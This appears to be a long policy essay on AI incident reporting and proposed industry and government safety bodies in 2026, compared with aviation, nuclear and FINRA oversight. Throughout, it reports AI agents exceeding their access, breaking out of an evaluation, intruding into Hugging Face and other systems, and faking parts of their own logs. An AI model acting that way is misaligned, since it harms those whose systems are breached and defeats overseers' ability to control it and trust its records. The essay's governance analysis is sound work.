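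The agencies advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, stop affected agents automatically and notify anyone whose systems were compromised. Before restarting an agent, a developer should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. After making any reports the law requires, it can send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Neither NIST nor the NSA regulates AI developers, which may make companies more candid, as NASA's role does in aviation. But the task force also expects full cooperation with law enforcement, and a company's lawyers will doubt that a candid report will be kept from other parts of the government.

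In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company complained that the practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Hugging Face was doing neither when the agents breached its systems. He wants organisations to keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems, where the agents can't reach them. He sells security services, but the breach supports his point, because Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions before it knew who was behind them.

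NIST reported that the more than 400 participants in its May workshop asked for common formats and consistent terms for incident reports. It plans to update its incident-response guidance and set up a group to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Two voluntary channels

Frontier developers could already warn one another through an information-sharing agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement's parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, it covers vulnerabilities that could compromise AI safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how members carry out and use the agreement.

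The warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach might have fitted the first or third category. But a developer could reasonably have regarded an internal outage as an ordinary technical fault, and outsiders cannot learn from the agreement's terms whether anyone shared information about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues for getting timely warnings to the people who can act on them. In this breach, those people worked at Hugging Face, and warnings shared under an agreement among frontier developers would not necessarily have reached them.

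On 4 August, a group of companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Hugging Face proposed a broader channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is still a draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and recommend remedies. No single company or part of the industry would control the findings.

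SAFE could publish some of its recommendations as software, such as tests, detection rules and standard configurations. This would make implementation easier to track, because a developer could run a new test overnight and send back the result, whereas an airline might take years to install a device across its fleet. But a passed test would only show that the developer had dealt with the failures SAFE had thought of, and a developer that knew the test could tune its systems to pass.

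The proposal emphasises learning over blame and enforcement. The Linux Foundation's announcement invites AI developers, cloud providers, researchers and standards organisations to help shape SAFE, but states no role for regulators. Unless that changes, SAFE would not be a joint safety body like CAST, where the FAA is a full member. Leaving regulators out might make SAFE easier to start and more acceptable to foreign companies, but it would have few ways to put pressure on a developer that ignored its advice.

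### What a better reporting system would require

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, provide a useful way to compare these schemes. They studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

1. What the system is for.
2. Who reports, and to whom.
3. Which types of incident they report.
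4. Whether harm must already have happened.
5. How anyone enforces the duty to report.
6. Whether reporters stay anonymous.
7. What happens after a report arrives.

SB 53 is fairly specific about the second choice and sets a high threshold for the fourth. SAFE would set a low threshold but has no enforcement. Wei and Heim also discuss combining mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary reports below it, which would let a regulator require reports of the worst events without having to define every minor one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs as a third source. Google, for example, publicly disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Fischer and Presta.

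On 18 September, the think tank GovAI made seven more specific proposals in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Each responds to a weakness that the Hugging Face case illustrates.

| GovAI's proposal | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI had warnings in May and early July |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An internal model broke out during an evaluation |
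| Require independent investigation of serious events | Three researchers had six days and agreed to limits |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI's statements to investigators later appeared in a lawsuit |
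| Require plans for fixes, follow them up and share the lessons | No outside body had a duty to check the remedies |

The last proposal is the most important for a safety body. The first six would produce more and better reports, but US aviation had found by the 1990s that reports achieve little without follow-up. Under GovAI's proposal, a developer would have to plan its fixes, and someone would check that it had made them and spread the lessons to other companies.

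Like INPO's evaluators, an AI inspector could ask for a demonstration, such as having the developer replay a recorded escape against its new controls. A more capable model may still find a different way out, so the inspector would need to return for each important new model, perhaps several times a year.

### What flight data have that AI data lack

Even complete reports would not show whether AI agents were becoming safer without data on exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. Airlines can turn a count of unstable approaches into a rate because they know how many landings they made, but AI companies rarely publish comparable figures. In the Australian case, OpenAI referred to a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A run may be a ten-second test or a week of work, so that total is of little use for estimating the risk in either.

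Suppose a developer's agents become safer, busier and better monitored, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 50 million |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 20 | 8 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Share that the developer detects and reports | 25% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 200 |

Reports quadruple even though the risk per task falls by 60 percent. Dividing the reports by the number of tasks helps, but the reported rate falls only from 5 to 4 per million, because the developer has also become better at finding incidents. An outsider who saw only the reports would think things had become four times worse.

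The safer agents have also caused twice as many incidents in total, and people outside the company may reasonably care more about the total than the rate. The rate also depends on the unit used. If the average task took one hour in the first year and four in the second, the risk per hour fell by 90 percent. Developers could report agent-hours and list separately the hours in which an agent could reach the internet or was running with reduced safeguards, since an agent has far fewer chances to break into another company during an hour spent editing a document.

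Incident counts also lack agreed definitions. California's complaint says that OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, an allegation that no court has tested. The executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts from four developers between July and October, and put the likely number above 80. Manifold's 59 incidents cover a longer period. Some of these figures count only disclosures, and others include events that companies kept private or may not have noticed, so nobody can combine them into a trend. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the federal practices count them separately.

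Aviation analysts can also pool years of flights by the same type of aircraft, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, or keep its name and change its tools and safeguards. Incident records therefore need the exact version, but Manifold found that only 12 percent of public incidents came with the exact model and version, and fewer than a quarter with a full account of the root cause. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that incidents are also hard to reproduce because AI models can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

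AI has no equivalent of the radar that lets outsiders track aircraft. A developer usually holds the only full record of what its agents did, and at OpenAI the agents tampered with part of that record. With open models, which anyone can download and run, even the developer may have no record. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. A body made up only of frontier developers would have trouble detecting such a failure.

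AI data do have one advantage, which is that a developer can store an agent's every command, along with much of its written reasoning, and search them months later for something nobody was looking for at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way. Much of the evidence a safety body would need already exists or would be cheap to store, so the harder problem is getting companies to search it and let others see the results.

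### Whether legal protection would shield powerful firms

Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the most dangerous for the company that writes them. A candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Safety engineers at other companies need those facts, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them against the company. Every developer's lawyers probably learned this from California's suit, which quotes a number that OpenAI had given to investigators.

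Critics can fairly object that a safe harbour, a legal protection for those who report, would mostly benefit some of the world's most powerful companies. A broad one might let a developer release careless agents, report each break-in afterwards, and leave the victims to cover the losses. AI companies also already face little legal risk, so they may not need much reward for reporting honestly. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In California's civil case, the attorney general wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000.

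Developers have also disclosed dozens of incidents without any special protection, but often months late and without giving the root cause, which other companies most need to know. Fear of lawsuits is one likely reason, although companies may also want to protect trade secrets or avoid revealing flaws they have not yet fixed.

A narrow protection would answer most of the objection. It could bar regulators from using a promptly filed near-miss report to penalise the company that sent it. Courts could still obtain the underlying logs, and the company would remain fully liable to anyone its agents harmed. The protection could lapse if the company failed to make the fix it promised, which would give companies a reason to welcome follow-up. Individual engineers, like mechanics and train crews, deserve stronger protection than their employers.

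Anonymity would do little to protect the companies. A pooled database can conceal which of dozens of airlines sent a report, but there are so few frontier developers that a report describing hundreds of agents and an unreleased model would reveal to everyone in the industry which company sent it. Because an AI safety body could not credibly promise anonymity, it would have to offer its members limits on how others could use their reports.

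## The AI safety bodies proposed and under construction in 2026

AI developers can draw on aviation and nuclear power when designing a safety body. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from each industry and makes seven recommendations, five for industry groups and two for national regulators. The industry recommendations are aimed at the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium linked to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

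They argue that voluntary groups can apply frontier developers' expertise and money to new risks. They also describe industry groups as key to the improvement in aviation and nuclear safety, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Nobody has separated the effects of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) or the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from those of new equipment and tougher rules. Airlines and nuclear plants also had a regulator that could stop them operating, and US frontier developers have no equivalent.

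In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, aviation professor James Higgins calls for an AI counterpart to CAST, in which AI companies, regulators, academics and others would look for hazards before they cause harm. Higgins points out that CAST's members decided early on that airlines would not compete over safety. He writes that AI companies appear to be working on safety separately, and mostly after something has gone wrong.

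He also suggests putting a button in every AI product that would send a user's report of a false or unsafe answer to both the company and the new body. This would give the body some data that no developer controls. But users can report only what they see, and no user was watching when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the body would still need developers' internal records.

The comparison with aviation has limits. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), AI capabilities change so quickly that what an audit before release must test keeps changing, and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. This disagreement could stop a body that works by consensus from acting. CAST could agree on terrain warnings because everyone counted flying into a mountain as a failure. An AI body might do best to start with hazards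 that are almost as clear, such as agents breaking into other people's computers.

The bodies that companies and politicians proposed in 2026 are very different, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each: who sits on it, who pays for it, whether it can issue safety recommendations, who tracks them, and what happens to a company that refuses them.

### Hassabis's plan and the Standards Authority

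Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He did so two days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the public outcry over the breach cannot have prompted him. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the body could be a partnership between government and industry, or a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms.

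On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to have the body running by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most public information about it comes from this report, which relies on unnamed sources, so the details may change.

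The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A fuller summary in Chinese, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

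As planned, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. Making the promises specific could be useful because an auditor can check whether a company has run five named tests and published the results, while nobody can check whether it has kept a promise to test its models "responsibly".

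The companies have not decided whether the Standards Authority should also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add tests of their own. But if the industry's body took over most of the testing, the government would lose some of its ability to judge the industry's tests.

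The main work of a joint safety body such as CAST is to study a type of accident, agree on what each party should change, and follow up. The four planned tasks don't include this. The Standards Authority would write general standards, and there is no public plan for it to issue a recommendation after a particular breach or track how companies respond. It could take on this work later, since its reporting rules might give it the necessary data.

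李 reports that the working group does not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The Standards Authority would write the criteria for which models qualify for assessment, so three companies would help decide which of their competitors' models need examining. Some people in the industry already worry that this will keep competitors out.

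The choice of leaders could ease some of these worries. The working group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed President Biden's science office. For scientific adviser, it has considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes and Christiano both know how to evaluate frontier models, but Christiano would need to give up that seat to be a credible judge of OpenAI. The group had not approached everyone on the list when The Information published its report.

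### What FINRA has by law

FINRA is a private non-profit that brokerage firms fund through fees. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the government under a 1938 law that let the industry regulate itself under public supervision. FINRA took over in 2007. Public members outnumber industry members on its board.

If a broker overcharges elderly clients, FINRA can demand the firm's records, bring a case before its own hearing panel, fine the firm and bar the broker from the industry. The firm cannot avoid this by resigning its membership, because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member. The broker cannot move to another firm either, since no member may employ him.

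The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. It inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties, and decides whether to approve most of its rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional.

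The Standards Authority would have none of these legal powers. A developer could stay out or leave after a bad assessment, and the Standards Authority could not compel it to hand over its agents' logs. The three founders could sign a contract promising to open their records and delay a release when an assessor objects, and courts might enforce it. But the contract would not bind a company that never signed, and an agreement among competitors to punish an outsider could break competition law.

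Insurers, large customers or government purchasing offices might give the Standards Authority some force by insisting that AI companies meet the new standards, though none is known to have promised to do so. INPO has no statutory powers either, but a US nuclear plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to it.

A regulator can also miss dangers that fall outside its legal authority. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage business but missed the fraud in his investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. An AI body that assessed models only before their public release could similarly miss dangers from models used only inside a company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI was not preparing to release.

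FINRA is also an odd model for learning from accidents, because much of its work is catching firms that break rules. A firm has good reason to hide a near miss from an organisation that can fine it. In aviation, NASA collects the confidential reports instead of the FAA, which punishes pilots. If the Standards Authority gains FINRA's powers, it should probably let another body collect near-miss reports. SAFE, the voluntary exchange that Hugging Face, Nvidia and others have proposed, could do this.

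### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan that leaves the largest developers to regulate themselves.

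Under the accord, each company promises to control its own models, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results, but there is no joint organisation. This may explain how Meta could sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, ETV Bharat reports.

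The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, handles the government's side. It formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the signers and agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
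| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It adds a little, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a company without one will be embarrassed. The second item also directly addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face, where agents entered systems they should never have reached.

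The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies say only that they "will aim" to have them meet by the deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so each company could write its own and set them at a level it already meets. The published terms also don't require auditors to share their findings with the public, other companies or the task force. If an auditor at Google discovered a flaw that Anthropic's agents share, nobody would be required to tell Anthropic.

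The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, but the Standards Authority, which would set auditors' qualifications, may not exist until 2027. The first auditors could therefore start work before the industry has agreed on who is competent. Companies could replace unqualified auditors later, but they may well prefer to keep one that has caused them no trouble.

The eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 give some reason for doubt. Many of the companies later disclosed little about how they were keeping them, especially the commitment to protect their models from theft. The new dates are an improvement, but someone still has to report whether companies meet them.

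In one respect, the task force's meetings resemble CAST more closely than the Standards Authority does, because companies and government officials use them to agree on who will do what by when. The task force could add safety recommendations to these meetings without a new law. After each serious incident, it could ask all six companies to adopt a specific fix, give them a deadline, and publish their answers. It has announced no plan to do so, and neither deployers nor employees take part in its meetings.

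### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want binding rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January, when bills that have not passed will lapse.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the best-known of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with support from both parties. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which would take 10,000 chips about four months if each performed 10^15 operations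 a second. Few companies can afford that much computing, so the Act would regulate few developers.

The bill would also stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It could therefore override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would override only less protective state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

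The FRONTIER Act could supply a joint safety body with data, though it would not set one up. CAST's members knew about accidents partly because the law required airlines to report them. If every large developer had to report serious incidents in the same format, a joint body could spend its time working out what to change instead of asking companies what had happened.

A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured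 testing. It would not have covered the breach, because the model was unreleased and the agents were taking a test. California's reporting law did not cover the breach either, partly for the same reason.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the main role to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each large developer and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. This reporting requirement is much stronger than the White House accord, which states no duty for auditors to warn the government.

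The department's power to stop a model would be narrow, however. It would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable danger in the near future, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage than that, so the department would have needed to show that the agents were likely to do far worse. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts describes the bill as an early, private draft, and Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power over it.

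In September, before any law required it, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic at the same level as its employees. This resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors at power plants, where they can enter the control room during routine operations. An evaluator with similar access might notice an ignored warning before it leads to an incident. But the commission chooses its own inspectors, and plant owners cannot remove them.

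The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make safety recommendations close to binding. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

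The NSA would not need the company's agreement, so this would avoid the weak wording that consensus produces. But it would also lose the main benefit of consensus, which is that the people who run a system help judge whether a fix will work. CAST can take two years over one study, while the NSA would have at most 60 days. If the review was not finished by then, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The reviews would also do little about models that a company uses only internally.

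### California, Australia and the scientists' letter

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was a compromise between self-regulation and a public regulator. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI systems as safe, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused. That protection would give companies a reason to join that the Standards Authority lacks. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would need to withdraw approval from certifiers whose clients kept having accidents.

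After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, accept independent evaluations and update their safeguards as standards change. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover. The announcement also left open whether companies' incident reports would be protected from being used against them, though an official review published the same day recommended exploring such protections.

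In October 2026 a group of scientists called in an open letter for a body that would handle both standards and incidents. This would make it easier to turn lessons from incidents into new standards. But incidents sometimes happen because a standard was wrong, and a body that wrote the standard would then be investigating itself. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the design of the airspace around Reagan National Airport partly because the NTSB hadn't designed it. The scientists' body would need at least a separate investigations office with the right to publish without approval from the rest of the body.

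Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress. The caucus could quickly get basic facts to lawmakers, but its members have many other duties, and a developer could refuse to tell them anything important.

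### The proposals compared

This table compares FINRA with the main proposals. Several entries are blank because the organisers have not announced those details or the sponsors are still rewriting the bill.

| Body or plan | Who sits on it | Who pays | Can it issue safety recommendations? | Who tracks them | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Industry and public governors | Member firms | It mainly enforces binding rules | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
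| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not announced | Plans cover standards only | Not announced | Not announced |
| White House accord | No separate body; officials meet six companies | Companies hire their own auditors | No formal role | Each company's board committee | No stated penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | No joint body | Not settled | Plans cover audits and reports | Not settled | Not settled |
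| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department and registered evaluators | Not settled | Evaluators review developers | Not settled | A court could halt a model, but only for extreme risks |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, Commerce and Defense | Presumably taxpayers | Yes, through the NSA | Presumably the NSA | The company generally could not release the model |
| Australia's regulator | Government officials | Not announced | Not announced | The regulator | "Significant penalties" |

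The column on recommendations is the most discouraging, because only the American AI Security Act clearly provides for them, and a government agency would write them alone. SAFE would also recommend remedies, but without a regulator taking part. Nobody has yet proposed a body in which developers, deployers and a regulator agree on specific fixes and then check one another's progress.

### Where employees stand

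Engineers at a frontier developer will often see warning signs before their managers do, and long before the public. Most of the proposals that mention whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger outside the usual chain of command) would protect them.

California's SB 53 already protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers nationwide, as would a bill that Obernolte has sponsored in the House. His wider package of AI proposals also includes support for whistleblowers. A Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue cleared a state House committee without dissent this year, then died in the senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable".

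These laws would help in an emergency, but they are a poor way to collect routine safety information. An engineer who blows the whistle usually has to decide that her company has done something seriously wrong, and she may lose her career even if the law protects her. Most near misses do not warrant whistleblowing. When agents at OpenAI misused internal software in May, the useful response would have been an ordinary report that other developers could read.

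The railways' close-call programme collects reports of this kind, and union members help review them. No known AI proposal reserves a seat for employees, and few AI engineers belong to a union that could fill one. Safety staff at each company could elect a representative instead, so that managers could not choose someone agreeable.

An employee representative would have conflicts of interest, because AI engineers often own shares in their company and could lose a lot of money if a recommendation delayed a new model. Engineers may still be franker than an executive about whether a safeguard works, because they have to use it themselves. A joint body could also let them speak without naming their employer, although in an industry this small, other members would often guess who it was.

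### The argument over self-regulation

Critics object that companies racing to build the most powerful AI should not decide for themselves how careful to be. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it, as Stan reports. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for years that technology companies write rules that suit themselves when government sets none.

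A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also objected that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum, whose founding members are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, already has aims similar to those of the Standards Authority. If the Authority merely duplicates the Forum, it could do harm by persuading Congress that the industry has AI safety under control.

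In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend private standards as a "second-best" approach. They accept that an ideal system of government would be better, but think practical obstacles put it out of reach. Events in 2026 support them to some extent. The executive order stalled, and no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Standards Authority could start work within weeks, while models change every few months.

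But the private standards that Mueller and Yoo defend come from open processes in which many kinds of people take part. Three companies are designing the Standards Authority in private and have not said whether customers, academics or smaller developers will have a vote. The argument for private standards therefore supports the Standards Authority only if it opens its process to more participants before it writes its rules.

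Private standards can also gain legal force later. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI agent, a judge or jury could treat a well-known industry standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Regulators can also adopt a standard, much as the FAA required terrain warning systems after CAST studied the accidents they prevent. Both possibilities give companies a reason to keep standards low, since a strict one might be cited in a complaint against them.

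The chemical industry's experience supports the critics' view. There is no convincing evidence that Responsible Care cut pollution, though it may have reduced accidents, which companies had their own reasons to avoid. The Standards Authority might similarly help prevent AI agents from breaking into other companies, since those incidents bring lawsuits and bad publicity. It would probably do less to reduce risks that developers can profit from taking.

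Supervision by a public agency, like the SEC's supervision of FINRA, would address much of the criticism, and the three companies originally wanted government oversight. An executive order could involve an agency, but it could not force developers to join or authorize a private body to fine them, so the Standards Authority would need a law to become a full counterpart of FINRA. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but warns that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with a Republican president in office.

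## How the number of firms affects such a body: helicopters, private aircraft, cars and AI

Three companies are designing the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and six have signed the White House accord. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had to reach about 70 airlines through their trade associations. Six chief executives can agree more quickly than 70, and economic theory suggests they may also be more willing to pay for safety.

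### Why a small group may pay for safety

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why an industry with few firms is more likely to fund work that benefits all of them. Suppose a study of how AI agents escape from their test environments would cost 10 and save the industry 100 in avoided accidents. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains 20, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole study. With 500 equal firms, each gains only 0.2, so none will pay for it, and the study doesn't happen even though it is worth ten times its cost.

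In this example, the break-even point is ten equal firms. Firms are rarely equal in size, so the size of the largest matters more than the number of firms. A firm with 15 percent of a 500-firm industry would gain 15 from the study and should be willing to pay for it.

Five firms may still fail to act, because each would rather get the benefit of 20 for free and may wait for another to pay. A joint safety body can solve this by charging each firm 2. It could also solve the problem in the industry of 500 firms by charging each 0.02, but it would need a way to collect from firms that benefit whether or not they pay.

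The example counts only what the industry itself gains. If accidents mostly hurt other people, the industry might gain 5 instead of 100, and then even a monopolist would not pay for the study. A shared reputation raises the industry's gain, as Joseph Rees argued about nuclear plants, whose owners could all suffer from one accident. Rivalry lowers the gain to the firm that pays. If sharing the study helps competitors release their next models sooner, and this costs the firm 15, its net gain of 10 becomes a loss of 5.

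Small groups of firms can also agree more easily on rules that are bad for everyone else. Five firms can settle on a weak rule and easily check that none of them makes the others look bad by doing more. They can also agree on an expensive rule that hurts newcomers. An annual audit costing $5 million is trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

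### Helicopters

Aviation provides a rough test of the theory, because parts of the industry with many more operators copied CAST's method. In September 2005, more than 250 people from 13 countries met in Montreal and adopted the method for helicopters, with a goal of cutting the accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The Vertical Flight Society, a technical association, became the secretariat of the new International Helicopter Safety Team. The team aimed to cut the rate from an average of 9.4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours to 1.9 by 2016, according to AIN's *Helo Accident Rate Drops* (2009).

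The worldwide rate had fallen to 6.2 by 2008, and AIN reported that the team's work might be having an effect. But *Looking Back from 2020* (Hirschberg, 2020) gives a rate of about 6.5 for 2011, so progress may already have stalled. It describes this as a 35 percent fall from 9.4, but those figures give a fall of 31 percent. The team missed its goal, and its organisers later merged it into a new body, the Vertical Aviation Safety Team.

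The United States did better than the world as a whole. The table combines figures from several sources, and the first two rates are calculated from percentages that FlightGlobal (2015) reported.

| Period | US helicopter accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Change from 2001–05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–05 average | 7.9 | |
| 2013 | 4.9 | −38% |
| 2014 | 3.64 | −54% |
| 2016 | 3.45 | −56% |
| 2017 (preliminary) | 3.55 | −55% |
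| 2019 (fiscal year) | 3.35 | −58% |

Colborn (2017), in *USHST Helicopter Safety Enhancements Aim to Reduce Accident Rate*, puts the US reduction after ten years at 53 percent and credits the team's initiatives. The timing offers some support for this, since the founders had seen no improvement in the years before 2005. But nearly all of the reduction had happened by 2014.

A separate US Helicopter Safety Team, formed in 2013, reported better results. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the team said that by 2016 the accident rate had fallen 27 percent since its creation and fatal accidents had fallen 43 percent. Hirschberg records an unexplained spike in accidents in 2013, so some of the later fall was probably regression to the mean.

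Hirschberg blames the plateau on operators who do not follow the recommendations. Private owners in particular have hardly adopted them, and the team has had little success in reaching small operators. He ran the Vertical Flight Society, so he was criticising a project his own organisation had helped create. His claim that the recommendations could clearly have achieved the 80 percent goal is less convincing. He supports it mainly by noting that operators with a safety management system had far fewer accidents, but careful operators are more likely to set one up.

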